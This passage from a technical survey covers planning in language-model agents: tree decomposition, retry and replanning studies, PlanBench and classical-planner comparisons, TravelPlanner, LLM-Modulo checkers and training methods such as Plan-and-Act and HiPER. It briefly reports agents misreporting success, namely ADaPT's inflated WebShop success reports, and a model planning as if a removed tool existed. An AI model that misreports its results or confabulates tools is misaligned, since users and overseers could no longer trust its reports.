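*A* ∪ *L* ∪ *E*, where *E* = *F* × *L*

An action from *E* combines a control-flow type from *F* with subtasks written in ordinary language. The program then starts an agent for each subtask, and the parent waits for the outcome. There are three control-flow types. A *sequence* stops at the first failure, like ADaPT's AND, and a *fallback* stops at the first success, like its OR. A *parallel* group runs every subtask regardless and takes a majority vote on the outcome. (Despite the name, the subtasks run one after another.)

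An agent sees only the history of its own subtask, so it also draws on two memories. One supplies examples of similar subtasks from earlier successful runs, and the other records where agents have seen each object.

The main test had 100 household tasks spread over several rooms, where an agent can see only what is around it. With the model Qwen 2.5 72B, ReAcTree completed 61% of them, and a ReAct loop with the same memories 31%. How much of this came from the tree depends on the model:

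| Model | Memories | ReAct | ReAcTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | None | 13% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Both | 31% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Examples only | 30% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Both | 33% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Both | 13% | 37% |

Splitting tasks helped the large Qwen model even without the memories, but it made the small one worse unless that model had suitable examples to follow. Llama gained almost nothing until its agents could share what they had seen, perhaps because separate agents otherwise have to search the same rooms again.

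ReAcTree's score fell from 61% to 46% when it could use only sequences. Removing just the parallel type made no difference, so the drop came from losing fallbacks. In one task, ReAcTree looked for a bottle of wine in other rooms after failing to find it in the kitchen, while the ReAct agent never left the kitchen.

The price was time. On 19 tasks that both designs completed with Llama 3.1 70B, ReAcTree took 199 seconds on average and ReAct 109.

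Choi and colleagues also sorted 39 of ReAcTree's failures by cause. Only four came from wrong or missing subtasks. Another 13 were failed searches, six of them because the agent had planned an incomplete search, and 12 were execution errors such as confusing two objects. In the remaining ten, the request was ambiguous. Even if the six incomplete searches count as bad plans, planning accounts for about a quarter of the failures. The four subtask errors were hard to recover from because ReAcTree has no way to revise a wrong set of subtasks once an agent has created it.

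### What a retry is worth

All these designs try to catch failures early because small chances of failure add up over a long plan. If a plan has 20 steps and each attempt at a step independently succeeds with a probability of 95%, all 20 steps succeed on the first attempt with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the system detects every failure and retries that step once, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. All 20 steps then succeed with a probability of 0.9975²⁰, or 95%.

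This result depends on perfect detection and on a retry that is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. More generally, if *p* is the chance that a step succeeds, *d* the share of failures that the system detects and *q* the chance that a retry works, then the chance that all *n* steps succeed is:

(*p* + (1 − *p*)*dq*)ⁿ

| Failures detected | Chance that a retry works | All 20 steps succeed |
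|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36% |
| All | 95% | 95% |
| Half | 95% | 59% |
| All | 50% | 60% |
| Half | 50% | 47% |

The formula still assumes that a failed step does no lasting damage and that the system never mistakes a success for a failure.

ADaPT's inflated success reports on WebShop show how often failures can go undetected. Repeated attempts also don't appear to be independent. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* reports that agents using Gemma 4 and a hierarchical plan won 60% of ALFWorld games, and 81% with three retries. Even three independent attempts in total would have won 94% (1 − 0.4³). Some games are apparently hard for the same model every time, so a useful retry has to change something, such as the search query, the plan or the size of the subtask.

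### When to call the planner again

Most of these comparisons are between systems that differ in several ways at once. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, varied only how far ahead the model plans. Their tasks were questions that an agent answers by looking things up in a database of facts or in Wikipedia. One version of the agent wrote all its tool calls in advance, and replanned the rest only if a call failed or returned nothing valid. The other wrote one call at a time and read each result. Both had the same tools and worked examples, and nearly identical instructions. These are some of the results:

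| Test and model | Full plan | Step by step | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA, GPT-5-mini | 80.4% | 78.2% | 11,224 | 25,665 |
| GrailQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| Combined HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Otani and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions. The full-plan and step-by-step versions scored within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations, and the full plan used fewer input tokens in all 20. They conclude that planning step by step has no consistent advantage on such tasks. That seems right, although the result for Qwen3 in the last row is a clear exception. Prompt caching would narrow the difference in cost, because most of the extra tokens are repeats.

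Gemini 3 Flash did badly when it worked step by step because it got stuck repeating calls. On the combined HotpotQA questions, it made the same call with the same input at least twice in 45.5% of tasks, but in only 5.9% when it wrote full plans. In one run, it searched for the occupations of director John Schlesinger, got an error and sent the same search again. With a full plan, it turned to the other director in the question and later came back to Schlesinger with a more specific search. The researchers suspect that writing out all the remaining steps makes a model more likely to rethink its approach.

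These tasks suit full plans because the tools and data are stable and a failed call is easy to detect, since it returns nothing valid. However, a search that returns a plausible but wrong fact doesn't trigger replanning. Otani and colleagues expect that planning step by step may still be better for exploration.

*PilotRL* (2025) offers some support for that. It describes a small model trained to act on a plan that it keeps updating. In BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions, the model's success rate was 14.96% lower when it updated the plan every five steps instead of every step, and it took more steps. But the researchers had trained the model to update its plan every step, so the comparison probably favours frequent updates.

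An agent can replan when something unexpected happens, rather than on a fixed schedule or after an outright failure. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that works alongside a partner and replans only when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533, compared with 1,490 for replanning every ten steps (43 replans) and 1,480 for letting a language model decide when to replan (119 replans). Reducing the number of replans matters more in longer runs, because the planner's prompt grows with the history and each call becomes slower. The system in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) therefore has a controller that decides whether to replan and how many tokens to use.

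For the Lisbon trip, the main choices compare as follows, again with ten steps, a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 500 new tokens per step:

| When the planner runs | Input tokens | A surprise it can handle | A surprise it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 9,000 | The fare is €310 instead of €180 | A strike leaves the fare search empty |
| Again after a failure | 13,500 with one failure after five steps | The empty fare search | The search returns a fare for the wrong month |
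| After every step | At least 42,500 | The wrong month, if the model notices it | A mistake that doesn't show in any result |
| When an executor fails at a subtask | 42,500 if the first attempt works, 74,500 in the example above | Finding a room takes several separate searches | The executor wrongly reports that it has found a room |

The best kind of plan varies with the task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested three models on four benchmarks with a fixed plan, a plan revised after every step, and a hierarchical plan, in which a lead model splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. Revising the plan after every step beat a fixed plan in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, including all three on ALFWorld, and lost in five. The hierarchical plan beat both in nine combinations and did worse than both in the other three, all on Mind2Web, a set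 of web browsing tasks.

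## Whether the plans are valid: planning tests and outside planners

The systems in the previous section mostly find out that a plan is bad by running it until a step fails. If a task has exact rules, a program can check the whole plan before any step runs. This check requires a strict definition of a good plan, which research on automated planning has long had.

A plan is *valid* if each step's preconditions hold when that step runs and the goal holds at the end. Formally, let *s*₀ be the set of facts true at the start, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ the steps, *s*ᵢ the set of facts true after step *a*ᵢ, and *G* the set of facts the goal requires. Each step changes the facts as an operator in a hierarchical task network does. The plan is valid if *s*ᵢ₋₁ contains the preconditions of *a*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n*, and *s*ₙ contains *G*. A valid plan may still use more steps or resources than necessary.

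### A plan that reads well and can't run

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a single hand stacks blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it. In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Here is a plausible plan:

| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? |
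|---|---|---|
| 1. Take yellow off orange | Yellow is on orange, nothing is on yellow, the hand is empty | Yes |
| 2. Pick up orange | Orange is on the table, nothing is on orange, the hand is empty | No, the hand is holding yellow |
| 3. Put orange on red | The hand is holding orange, nothing is on red | The plan never gets this far |

A person with two hands could follow these instructions, which is probably why the mistake is easy to miss. Putting the yellow block on the table after step 1 makes the plan valid.

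The problem comes from a test in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). GPT-4's six-step plan was valid but longer than necessary, because it also took the red block off the blue one.

### The case against language models as planners

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves. They distinguished knowledge of a subject from the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan whose parts don't interfere with each other. To plan a trip, for example, a planner must know that it involves a flight and a room, and must also make sure the flight doesn't use up the money for the room. They thought that language models had a great deal of knowledge and that researchers often mistook it for the ability to plan. In their view, a model recalls something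 close to plans in its training text, which they called approximate retrieval.

One theoretical argument they make is that a model can't be doing principled reasoning when it answers, because it takes constant time to produce each token, however hard the problem is. But a model can write more tokens for a harder problem. They considered this objection only in a footnote, where they say that a chain of thought essentially changes the original prompt. That may have been a fair reply in 2024, but it doesn't work well against reasoning models, which set the length of their own output.

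The other arguments are empirical. GPT-4 was bad at graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points need different colours, and no better at checking solutions. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. Kambhampati and colleagues explained successes in settings such as ALFWorld by arguing that the experiments either pursued one subgoal at a time or relied on an environment where the model could recover from mistakes.

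### PlanBench and the disguised names

PlanBench tests whether language models can plan. It has 600 problems about stacking blocks, known as Blocksworld, and 285 about moving packages by truck and plane. The prompt describes the permitted actions with their preconditions and effects, and a program checks whether the model's plan is valid. Other tests in the set cover related skills, such as predicting the result of a series of actions. GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems and correctly predicted the state after a series of actions in 31.8% of cases.

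To separate planning from recall, the researchers also disguised the problems. They replaced the names of actions, objects and facts with misleading words or random strings, so "pick up the orange block" might become "attack object c". The rules stay the same. A *classical planner*, a program that searches for a valid plan in a formal description, is unaffected by the change. Language models were affected badly. With one worked example in the prompt, they solved these shares of 600 problems:

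| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% | 2.5% |

This was strong evidence for the retrieval view at the time. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) later reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did much better on PlanBench than earlier models but was still far from solving it.

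By 2026 at least one model had more or less solved the parts of PlanBench used in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 3 Flash scored between 96.8% and 99.2% on four sets of problems, two of them disguised. GPT-5.4 scored 7.3% to 49.3% on the same sets, which is odd because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. The cause may be a setting, such as how long the model reasoned. The scoring was also imprecise. GPT-5-mini graded each plan against a reference answer, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the scores for a set varied by 6 to 10 points.

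### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a stricter test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition and checked every plan with VAL, a standard validation program. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans need over 1,000 steps. The models received each problem in PDDL, the formal language that classical planners read, and had no tools. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem.

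| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a common classical baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best classical planner, and almost as many when the names were meaningless. Its lead depends on the mix of domains. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best classical planner solved 31. On problems about planetary rovers, it solved 16 and LAMA solved 34.

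The model's reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised problems in four of the eight domains. In Sokoban, it identified the box-pushing puzzle from its structure alone. But recognition doesn't seem to explain the result. With the names disguised, the model solved seven fewer problems both in the four domains it recognised (104 to 97) and in the four it never did (141 to 134). The disguise also made it reason for longer, and it sometimes used up its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

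*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two classical planners on problems chosen to be hard for classical planners, and stopped each attempt after five minutes. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains, while the better classical planner solved 22 in one and 31 in the other. Given these conditions, the results are weak evidence about planning in general.

These results refute the claim that language models can't produce valid plans by themselves, and they make it hard to maintain that the strongest models only retrieve plans. The claim that language models can't guarantee valid plans still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and Corrêa and colleagues needed VAL to separate its valid plans from its invalid ones. Scorpion Maidu failed on 126, but when a correctly built classical planner runs out of time, it reports that it has found no plan rather than returning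 an invalid one. Classical planners also often finish within seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need clusters of specialised chips. All these tests accept any valid plan, and classical planners keep a clear advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

### TravelPlanner

Few requests come with a complete list of preconditions and effects, but it may still be possible to check many of their requirements by program. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, did this for 1,225 trips of three, five or seven days within the United States. The agent has six search tools, covering nearly four million records, most of them flights. Its plan has to meet two kinds of constraint:

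- *hard constraints* from the user, which always include a budget and may include others, such as the type of room or a refusal to fly;
- eight *commonsense constraints* that the request doesn't mention, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice and staying the minimum number of nights that a room requires.

Graduate students wrote a plan for every request, so each has at least one solution. The researchers then reset the budgets to match the cost of these plans, which left little slack.

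GPT-4-Turbo, working in a ReAct loop, met all the constraints in 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, and the other models met them in none. Some failures began with the search. For three-day trips, GPT-4-Turbo recorded 0.7 flight searches on average, while the reference plans needed two. In other runs, the agent searched for dates in the wrong year, found nothing and kept trying the same dates.

Searching was only part of the problem, because GPT-4-Turbo's success rate was just 4.4% even when it was given all the necessary information. Its plans satisfied 80.6% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of plans satisfied all eight. If the constraints were independent, about 18% of plans (0.806⁸) would do so, so the low score mostly reflects the difficulty of satisfying all eight at once. Constraints on the trip as a whole were especially hard. Even on the easiest requests, only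 37.4% of plans kept to the budget.

Current scores are far higher. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the 180 validation requests and 80% on the hardest third of them. It used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a system that retrieves information, plans, and then revises the plan up to eight times. Since GPT-4o is only slightly newer than GPT-4-Turbo, most of the gain probably came from the system around the model, so the 91.1% does not measure what newer models can do alone.

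*TREK* (2026), a later travel test, also points to a weakness in the scoring. GPT-4-Turbo converts each written itinerary into a structured form, which a program then checks. A conversion error can therefore change a plan's score.

Unstated conventions can matter just as much. La Malfa and colleagues tested newer models on trip planning in Natural Plan, a Google benchmark, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4% while GPT-5.4 scored 5.3%. They found that the answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure. If GPT-5.4 did the same, much of the gap comes from how it counted days.

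### Translating the request for a classical planner

One way to get guarantees is to let a classical planner do the planning. In LLM+P, a design from 2023, the language model translates the request into PDDL and the planner solves it. PDDL splits a problem into two files. The *domain* file defines the actions, and the *problem* file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. For the blocks above, the important parts would be:

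```
Domain:
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (on-table ?b) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (clear ?b))
               (not (on-table ?b)) (not (hand-empty))))

Problem:
(:init (on red blue) (on yellow orange) (clear red) (clear yellow)
       (on-table blue) (on-table orange) (hand-empty))
(:goal (on orange red))
```

The planner can't make the earlier mistake, because taking the yellow block off the orange one makes `hand-empty` false and `pick-up` requires it to be true.

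Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, used this division of labour for a robot arm. They wrote the domain file by hand, so the language model can't invent an ability the robot lacks. The model writes the problem file from the spoken request and the objects the cameras detect. If it sets an impossible goal, the planner finds no plan and the arm doesn't move. A goal that is possible but wrong would get past the planner, so it helps that the user reviews the plan before the arm moves.

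La Malfa and colleagues had the language model write both files. After each attempt, a controlling model reads the error messages from the planner and a validation program, and picks a specialised prompt to repair the files, for up to four rounds. On the four PlanBench sets, this raised GPT-5.4's average from 28% to 97.5% but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which was already at about 97%.

Somebody has to supply the planner with a correct formal description, because it guarantees only that its plan is valid for the files it receives. If the model writes `(on red orange)` instead of `(on orange red)`, the planner will return a valid plan for the wrong tower. In the Lisbon example, a domain file that leaves out the cost of food would allow a plan that the traveller can't afford.

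Some of La Malfa and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical problem. On Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone but only 20% when it had to translate them into PDDL, so for a strong model, translation can add more errors than the planner removes. GPT-5 improved slightly with translation, from 34% to 40%. Translation also did little for GPT-5.4 on scheduling tasks such as finding a meeting time, which require satisfying many constraints at once rather than working out a long sequence of actions.

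### Letting checkers reject the plan

Kambhampati and colleagues thought that using a language model only as a translator wasted its knowledge. It also limits the system to problems that a classical planner can express and solve in reasonable time. They proposed *LLM-Modulo*, in which the model suggests a plan and outside checkers accept or reject it:

1. The language model writes a candidate plan.
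2. Each checker tests one aspect of the plan, such as preconditions, timing or cost. If a checker needs a special format, a language model can convert the plan.
3. If every checker of a strict requirement accepts the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

The checkers' objections can be as brief as "try again" or as detailed as a list of every error. Language models may be used to check matters of taste, but not strict requirements.

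For the Lisbon trip, one checker could add up the prices and another could look up whether the flight exists. Each is much easier to write than a full description of travel. The main attraction of the design is that it can work with partial checks where no complete domain file exists. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner may be orders of magnitude more efficient when it can solve the problem.

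In the experiments, VAL checked plans for PlanBench problems, and all the plans the system returned were valid. Within 15 rounds, the share of problems solved rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in package delivery, but it reached only about 10% when the Blocksworld names were disguised. A checker can't help if the model never proposes a good plan. GPT-4's 4.3% success rate on the disguised problems would have grown to 48% over 15 independent attempts (1 − 0.957¹⁵), so the model was evidently failing on the same problems repeatedly.

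The researchers also turned TravelPlanner's constraints into checkers. Ten rounds of checking raised the score to about six times the baseline, which was only 0.7% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, so most requests would still have failed. Language models wrote several of the checkers.

A stronger model makes the combination more useful, but the checkers are still needed. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) added outside checkers to o1, which improved its results further and guaranteed that whatever the combined system returned was correct. That guarantee covers only the rules in the checkers, so a budget checker that leaves out food costs will approve the same unaffordable trip as the classical planner.

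### Extra tools, missing tools and impossible requests

Many agent tasks have no formal rules, so tests of them rely on looser judgments. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,209 cases from 22 domains, with text, images and video. In some cases, the model writes a complete plan with all its tool calls. In others, it sees the first part of a run and predicts the next one to three actions. A language model then judges the answer using a reference solution, and may accept a different plan if it would work. "Correct" is therefore a weaker standard here than "valid" is in PlanBench.

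| Model | Whole plan | Next actions | Whole plan, smaller sample | Same sample with extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 26.7% | 21.4% |

For the last column, the researchers added two to ten tools that resembled the right ones but were irrelevant. GPT-5 lost 22 points on whole plans but less than seven when it only had to predict the next actions. A whole plan contains more tool choices, and one wrong choice can spoil the rest. Developers who give an agent every available tool may therefore make its plans worse.

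The researchers also made 400 requests impossible, so the right response was to refuse them. GPT-5 refused 80% of requests with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 16% of requests for which the researchers had removed an essential tool. In the other cases, it presumably planned as if the tool or some substitute existed. A classical planner with a correct domain file avoids this problem because it can use only the actions in that file.

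In Sun and colleagues' tests, the open model InternVL3.5-241B raised its share of correct whole plans from 22% to 51% by criticising its plans with a list of common error types. Without the list, it reached only 29%. These results contradict the claim that self-criticism never helps, though self-criticism also lowered the model's accuracy on next actions from 79% to 72%.

Better plans led to somewhat better execution. On 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash revised its plans after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. The share of plans judged correct rose from 43% to 83.5%, but the average reward for carrying them out rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Either many failures had causes other than bad plans, or the judge overrated plans that followed the criticism, which used the same error categories as the scoring.

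### Constraints that appear one at a time

People seldom state all their requirements in advance. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 307 household tasks in which the model learns about a constraint only by breaking it. Suppose the task is to get the wrinkles out of a suit. The model suggests an iron, and a simulated user replies that there is no iron at home. The model then suggests a hair straightener, and the user replies that they worry about tools that get very hot. The model has to find a method that respects both constraints and any others it runs into. In the main test, each task had about 20 hidden constraints on the available tools and 22 on the user's preferences.

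A task ends when a plan breaks no constraint, when the turns run out, or when the model breaks only constraints it already knows about two turns in a row. To count as a success, the final plan also needs an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 from three language models on each of four criteria: whether the tools are available, whether they would physically work as described, whether the plan would accomplish the task, and whether it is safe.

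| Model | Final plan met all constraints | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 17.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more formal problems than any classical planner in Corrêa and colleagues' test, did only half as well as GPT-5 here. It was the best at satisfying constraints, but its plans often wouldn't have accomplished the task well enough. Part of the gap may come from the cut-off of 4. Gemini's average rating for accomplishing the task was 4.06, and GPT-5's was 4.57. With so many ratings near the cut-off, a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could change the success rate a lot.

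The models that succeeded most often also ran into more new constraints per turn. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models proposed more varied plans after each objection. That seems plausible because a model that keeps making small changes to a blocked plan has little chance of finding a different method.

Forgetting was a fairly small problem. When the researchers repeated every known constraint in the prompt at each turn, full success rose by less than three points for three of four models. The share of plans that met all the constraints usually rose by 5 to 15 points, but the plans were still mostly not good enough. Telling a model which quality its plan lacked raised success by about 10 points. But it also led the models to break constraints they had previously satisfied, and the share of plans that met every constraint fell by 20 to 40 points.

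## Training models to plan and to execute

Checkers can only reject plans, whereas training can make a model propose better ones. It deals with two problems that prompting leaves unsolved.

One problem is that models had seldom been trained on plans for the website or household they were supposed to work in. In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the open model Llama 3.3 70B on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites such as an online shop and a forum. The model completed 9.85% of the tasks by itself and 14.21% when a second copy wrote a plan first. A planner that has never been trained on a site lacks information about which pages it has, and the executor has had little training in turning a plan entry and a page of HTML into a click.

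The second problem, called *credit assignment*, is that the outcome of a long task doesn't show which decisions caused it. Suppose an agent takes 30 actions to arrange the Lisbon trip and goes over budget because it chose the wrong dates at action 12. A training method that penalises the whole run will discourage the fare search, which was fine, as much as the choice of dates.

### Plans worked out from successful runs

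Erdogan and colleagues avoided the second problem by training only on examples to copy. The difficulty was that recordings of web tasks contain clicks and typing but no plans. Asking GPT-4o for plans directly didn't work well, because it hadn't seen the sites either. They therefore had it work backwards:

1. GPT-4o writes new tasks similar to the training tasks. An existing web agent attempts them, and a scoring model keeps the runs that seem to have succeeded.
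2. GPT-4o reads each successful run and writes a plan that would have led to it. It also has to list which actions belong to which plan entry. If the task was to follow the top contributor to a software project, the click on "Contributors" belongs to the entry "Navigate to the Contributors section".
3. A run has about eight actions, so it provides eight examples for the executor but only one for the planner. To make up the difference, GPT-4o writes another 10,000 pairs of tasks and plans in the style of the existing ones. This took less than an hour, because nobody had to run the plans.
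4. The researchers look at where the trained planner fails on a separate set of tasks, and GPT-4o writes 5,000 more pairs resembling the training examples relevant to those failures.

They then fine-tuned two copies of Llama, continuing the model's training on the new examples. One copy, the planner, learned to turn a task into a plan, and the other, the executor, learned to turn a plan and the current page into the next action.

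A fixed plan can only include a general step such as "identify the top contributor and follow them", because the contributor's name isn't available when the plan is generated. The planner in the full system therefore generates a new plan after every action, based on the current page and the earlier plans and actions. Once the list of contributors is open, the new plan can include the name, so the plan also serves as a memory. GPT-4o produced the training examples for this replanning too, from the original plan and the run up to that point. In the final version, both models generate a chain of thought before their output.

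The table shows the share of tasks completed as the researchers improved the planner. Each row from the third on adds to the one before:

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained on the benchmark's own 1,113 examples | 22.4% | 20.6% |
| + plans from new successful runs | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| + 10,000 invented plans | 27.1% | 39.4% |
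| + 5,000 plans aimed at failures | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| + a new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |
| + chain of thought | – | 57.6% |

The trained executor completed 61 tasks on its own but only 39 with an untrained planner, apparently because the plans didn't fit the sites. Training the planner on the small original set didn't help, because it learned those examples too closely and did badly on new tasks. The two together outperformed the executor alone only after the planner was trained on the 10,000 invented plans, and then by just four tasks.

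The executor completed 11 more tasks with the best fixed plan than with no plan, and replanning added another 17. But a planner that sees every new page and rewrites its plan after every action is close to a ReAct loop with two model calls per step. The planner was also trained on thousands of examples that the lone executor never received. This extra data can't fully explain the gain, though, because adding 923 new runs to the lone executor's training helped it complete only one more task. With the replanning planner, even the untrained executor completed 73 tasks, more than the trained executor completed alone.

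The method needs an agent that can already complete some of the tasks, and replanning after every action is slow. In early 2025, the trained open Llama models scored 45.7% on the full WebArena benchmark, the same as the best earlier system in the comparison, which prompted the commercial model GPT-4-Turbo.

*Beyond ReAct* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner to write task graphs like HuggingGPT's. Successful runs can include useless actions, which a model trained to copy those runs may learn too. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses a teacher model to divide each recorded run into subgoals and mark the actions that weren't the best choice.

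### Separate credit for subgoals and actions

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, dealt with credit assignment directly, using reinforcement learning. Their agent is a single model that writes three things at every turn:

- KEEP or SWITCH, to continue with its current subgoal or replace it;
- the subgoal, copied unchanged after KEEP and new after SWITCH;
- one action.

Let *s*ₜ be the situation at turn *t*, *o*ₜ the subgoal, *a*ₜ the action, and *q*ₜ the switch decision, which is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP. The probability of the model's output at that turn is:

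*π*(*q*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *o*ₜ₋₁) × *π*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ)^*q*ₜ × *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

After KEEP, the middle factor is 1 because the subgoal can't change. This setup is close to the options framework of Sutton and colleagues, with the switch decision as the termination condition. Here a subgoal can be any text, whereas most earlier systems of this kind chose from a fixed set of options.

To assign credit, a second network learns to estimate two values. *V*ʰ(*s*) is the reward to expect if the model chooses a new subgoal in situation *s*, and *V*ˡ(*s*, *o*) is the reward to expect if it acts under subgoal *o*. In the simplest case, the credit for a subgoal is:

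reward while it was active + *V*ʰ(situation at the next switch) − *V*ʰ(situation when it began)

Suppose the agent has to clean a cup and put it in the cabinet. It finds and cleans the cup but then wanders around until its steps run out, so it gets no reward. With invented values, the credit would be:

| Subgoal | *V*ʰ when it began | *V*ʰ at the next switch | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cup | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
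| Clean the cup | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| Put the cup in the cabinet | 0.85 | 0 (the run is over) | −0.85 |

Training then makes the first two choices more likely, even though the run failed. (In practice, HiPER also mixes in the results of later subgoals.) Each action similarly gets credit for improving the expected reward under the current subgoal. At the last action before a switch, the calculation uses *V*ʰ of the new situation, which connects the two levels.

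The switch decision has its own formula, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to switching:

(*q*ₜ − *p*) × (*V*ʰ(*s*ₜ) − *V*ˡ(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ₋₁))

For an agent already holding the cup, continuing to "find a cup" might be worth 0.60 and a new subgoal 0.70. If the probability of switching, *p*, was 0.25, switching receives a credit of 0.75 × 0.10 = +0.075 and keeping the old subgoal receives −0.025. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the value estimates are exact, this method gives less noisy credit for actions than the equivalent method without subgoals.

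They compared HiPER with four "flat" methods, which treat a run as one sequence of actions. PPO estimates the expected reward as the run goes on. RLOO and GRPO compare whole attempts at the same task, and GiGPO also compares actions taken from the same situation. All of them trained small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters:

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
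|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 82.8% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| RLOO | 69.7% | 75.5% | 52.1% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 85.4% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 97.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% |

On ALFWorld, the 7B model reached 80% success after about 50 training steps with HiPER and about 140 with PPO or GRPO. HiPER had a large lead over GiGPO on tasks with several parts, such as finding two objects and putting both away, where the 7B model succeeded 95.5% of the time with HiPER and 79.2% with GiGPO.

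Some of this improvement comes from the output format rather than the separate credit. When PPO, GRPO and GiGPO used the same three fields, PPO's score with the 1.5B model on ALFWorld rose from 68.2% to 81.3% and GiGPO's from 86.7% to 91.1%, while GRPO's hardly changed. HiPER builds on PPO, so PPO with the new format is the fairest comparison, and separate credit added another 14 points there. HiPER's lead over GiGPO with the new format is only four points, not much more than the variation between training runs. Without any training, the format lowered the model's score from 8.3% to 2.9%, so subgoals seem to help a small model only once it has learned to use them.

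### How much detail a plan needs

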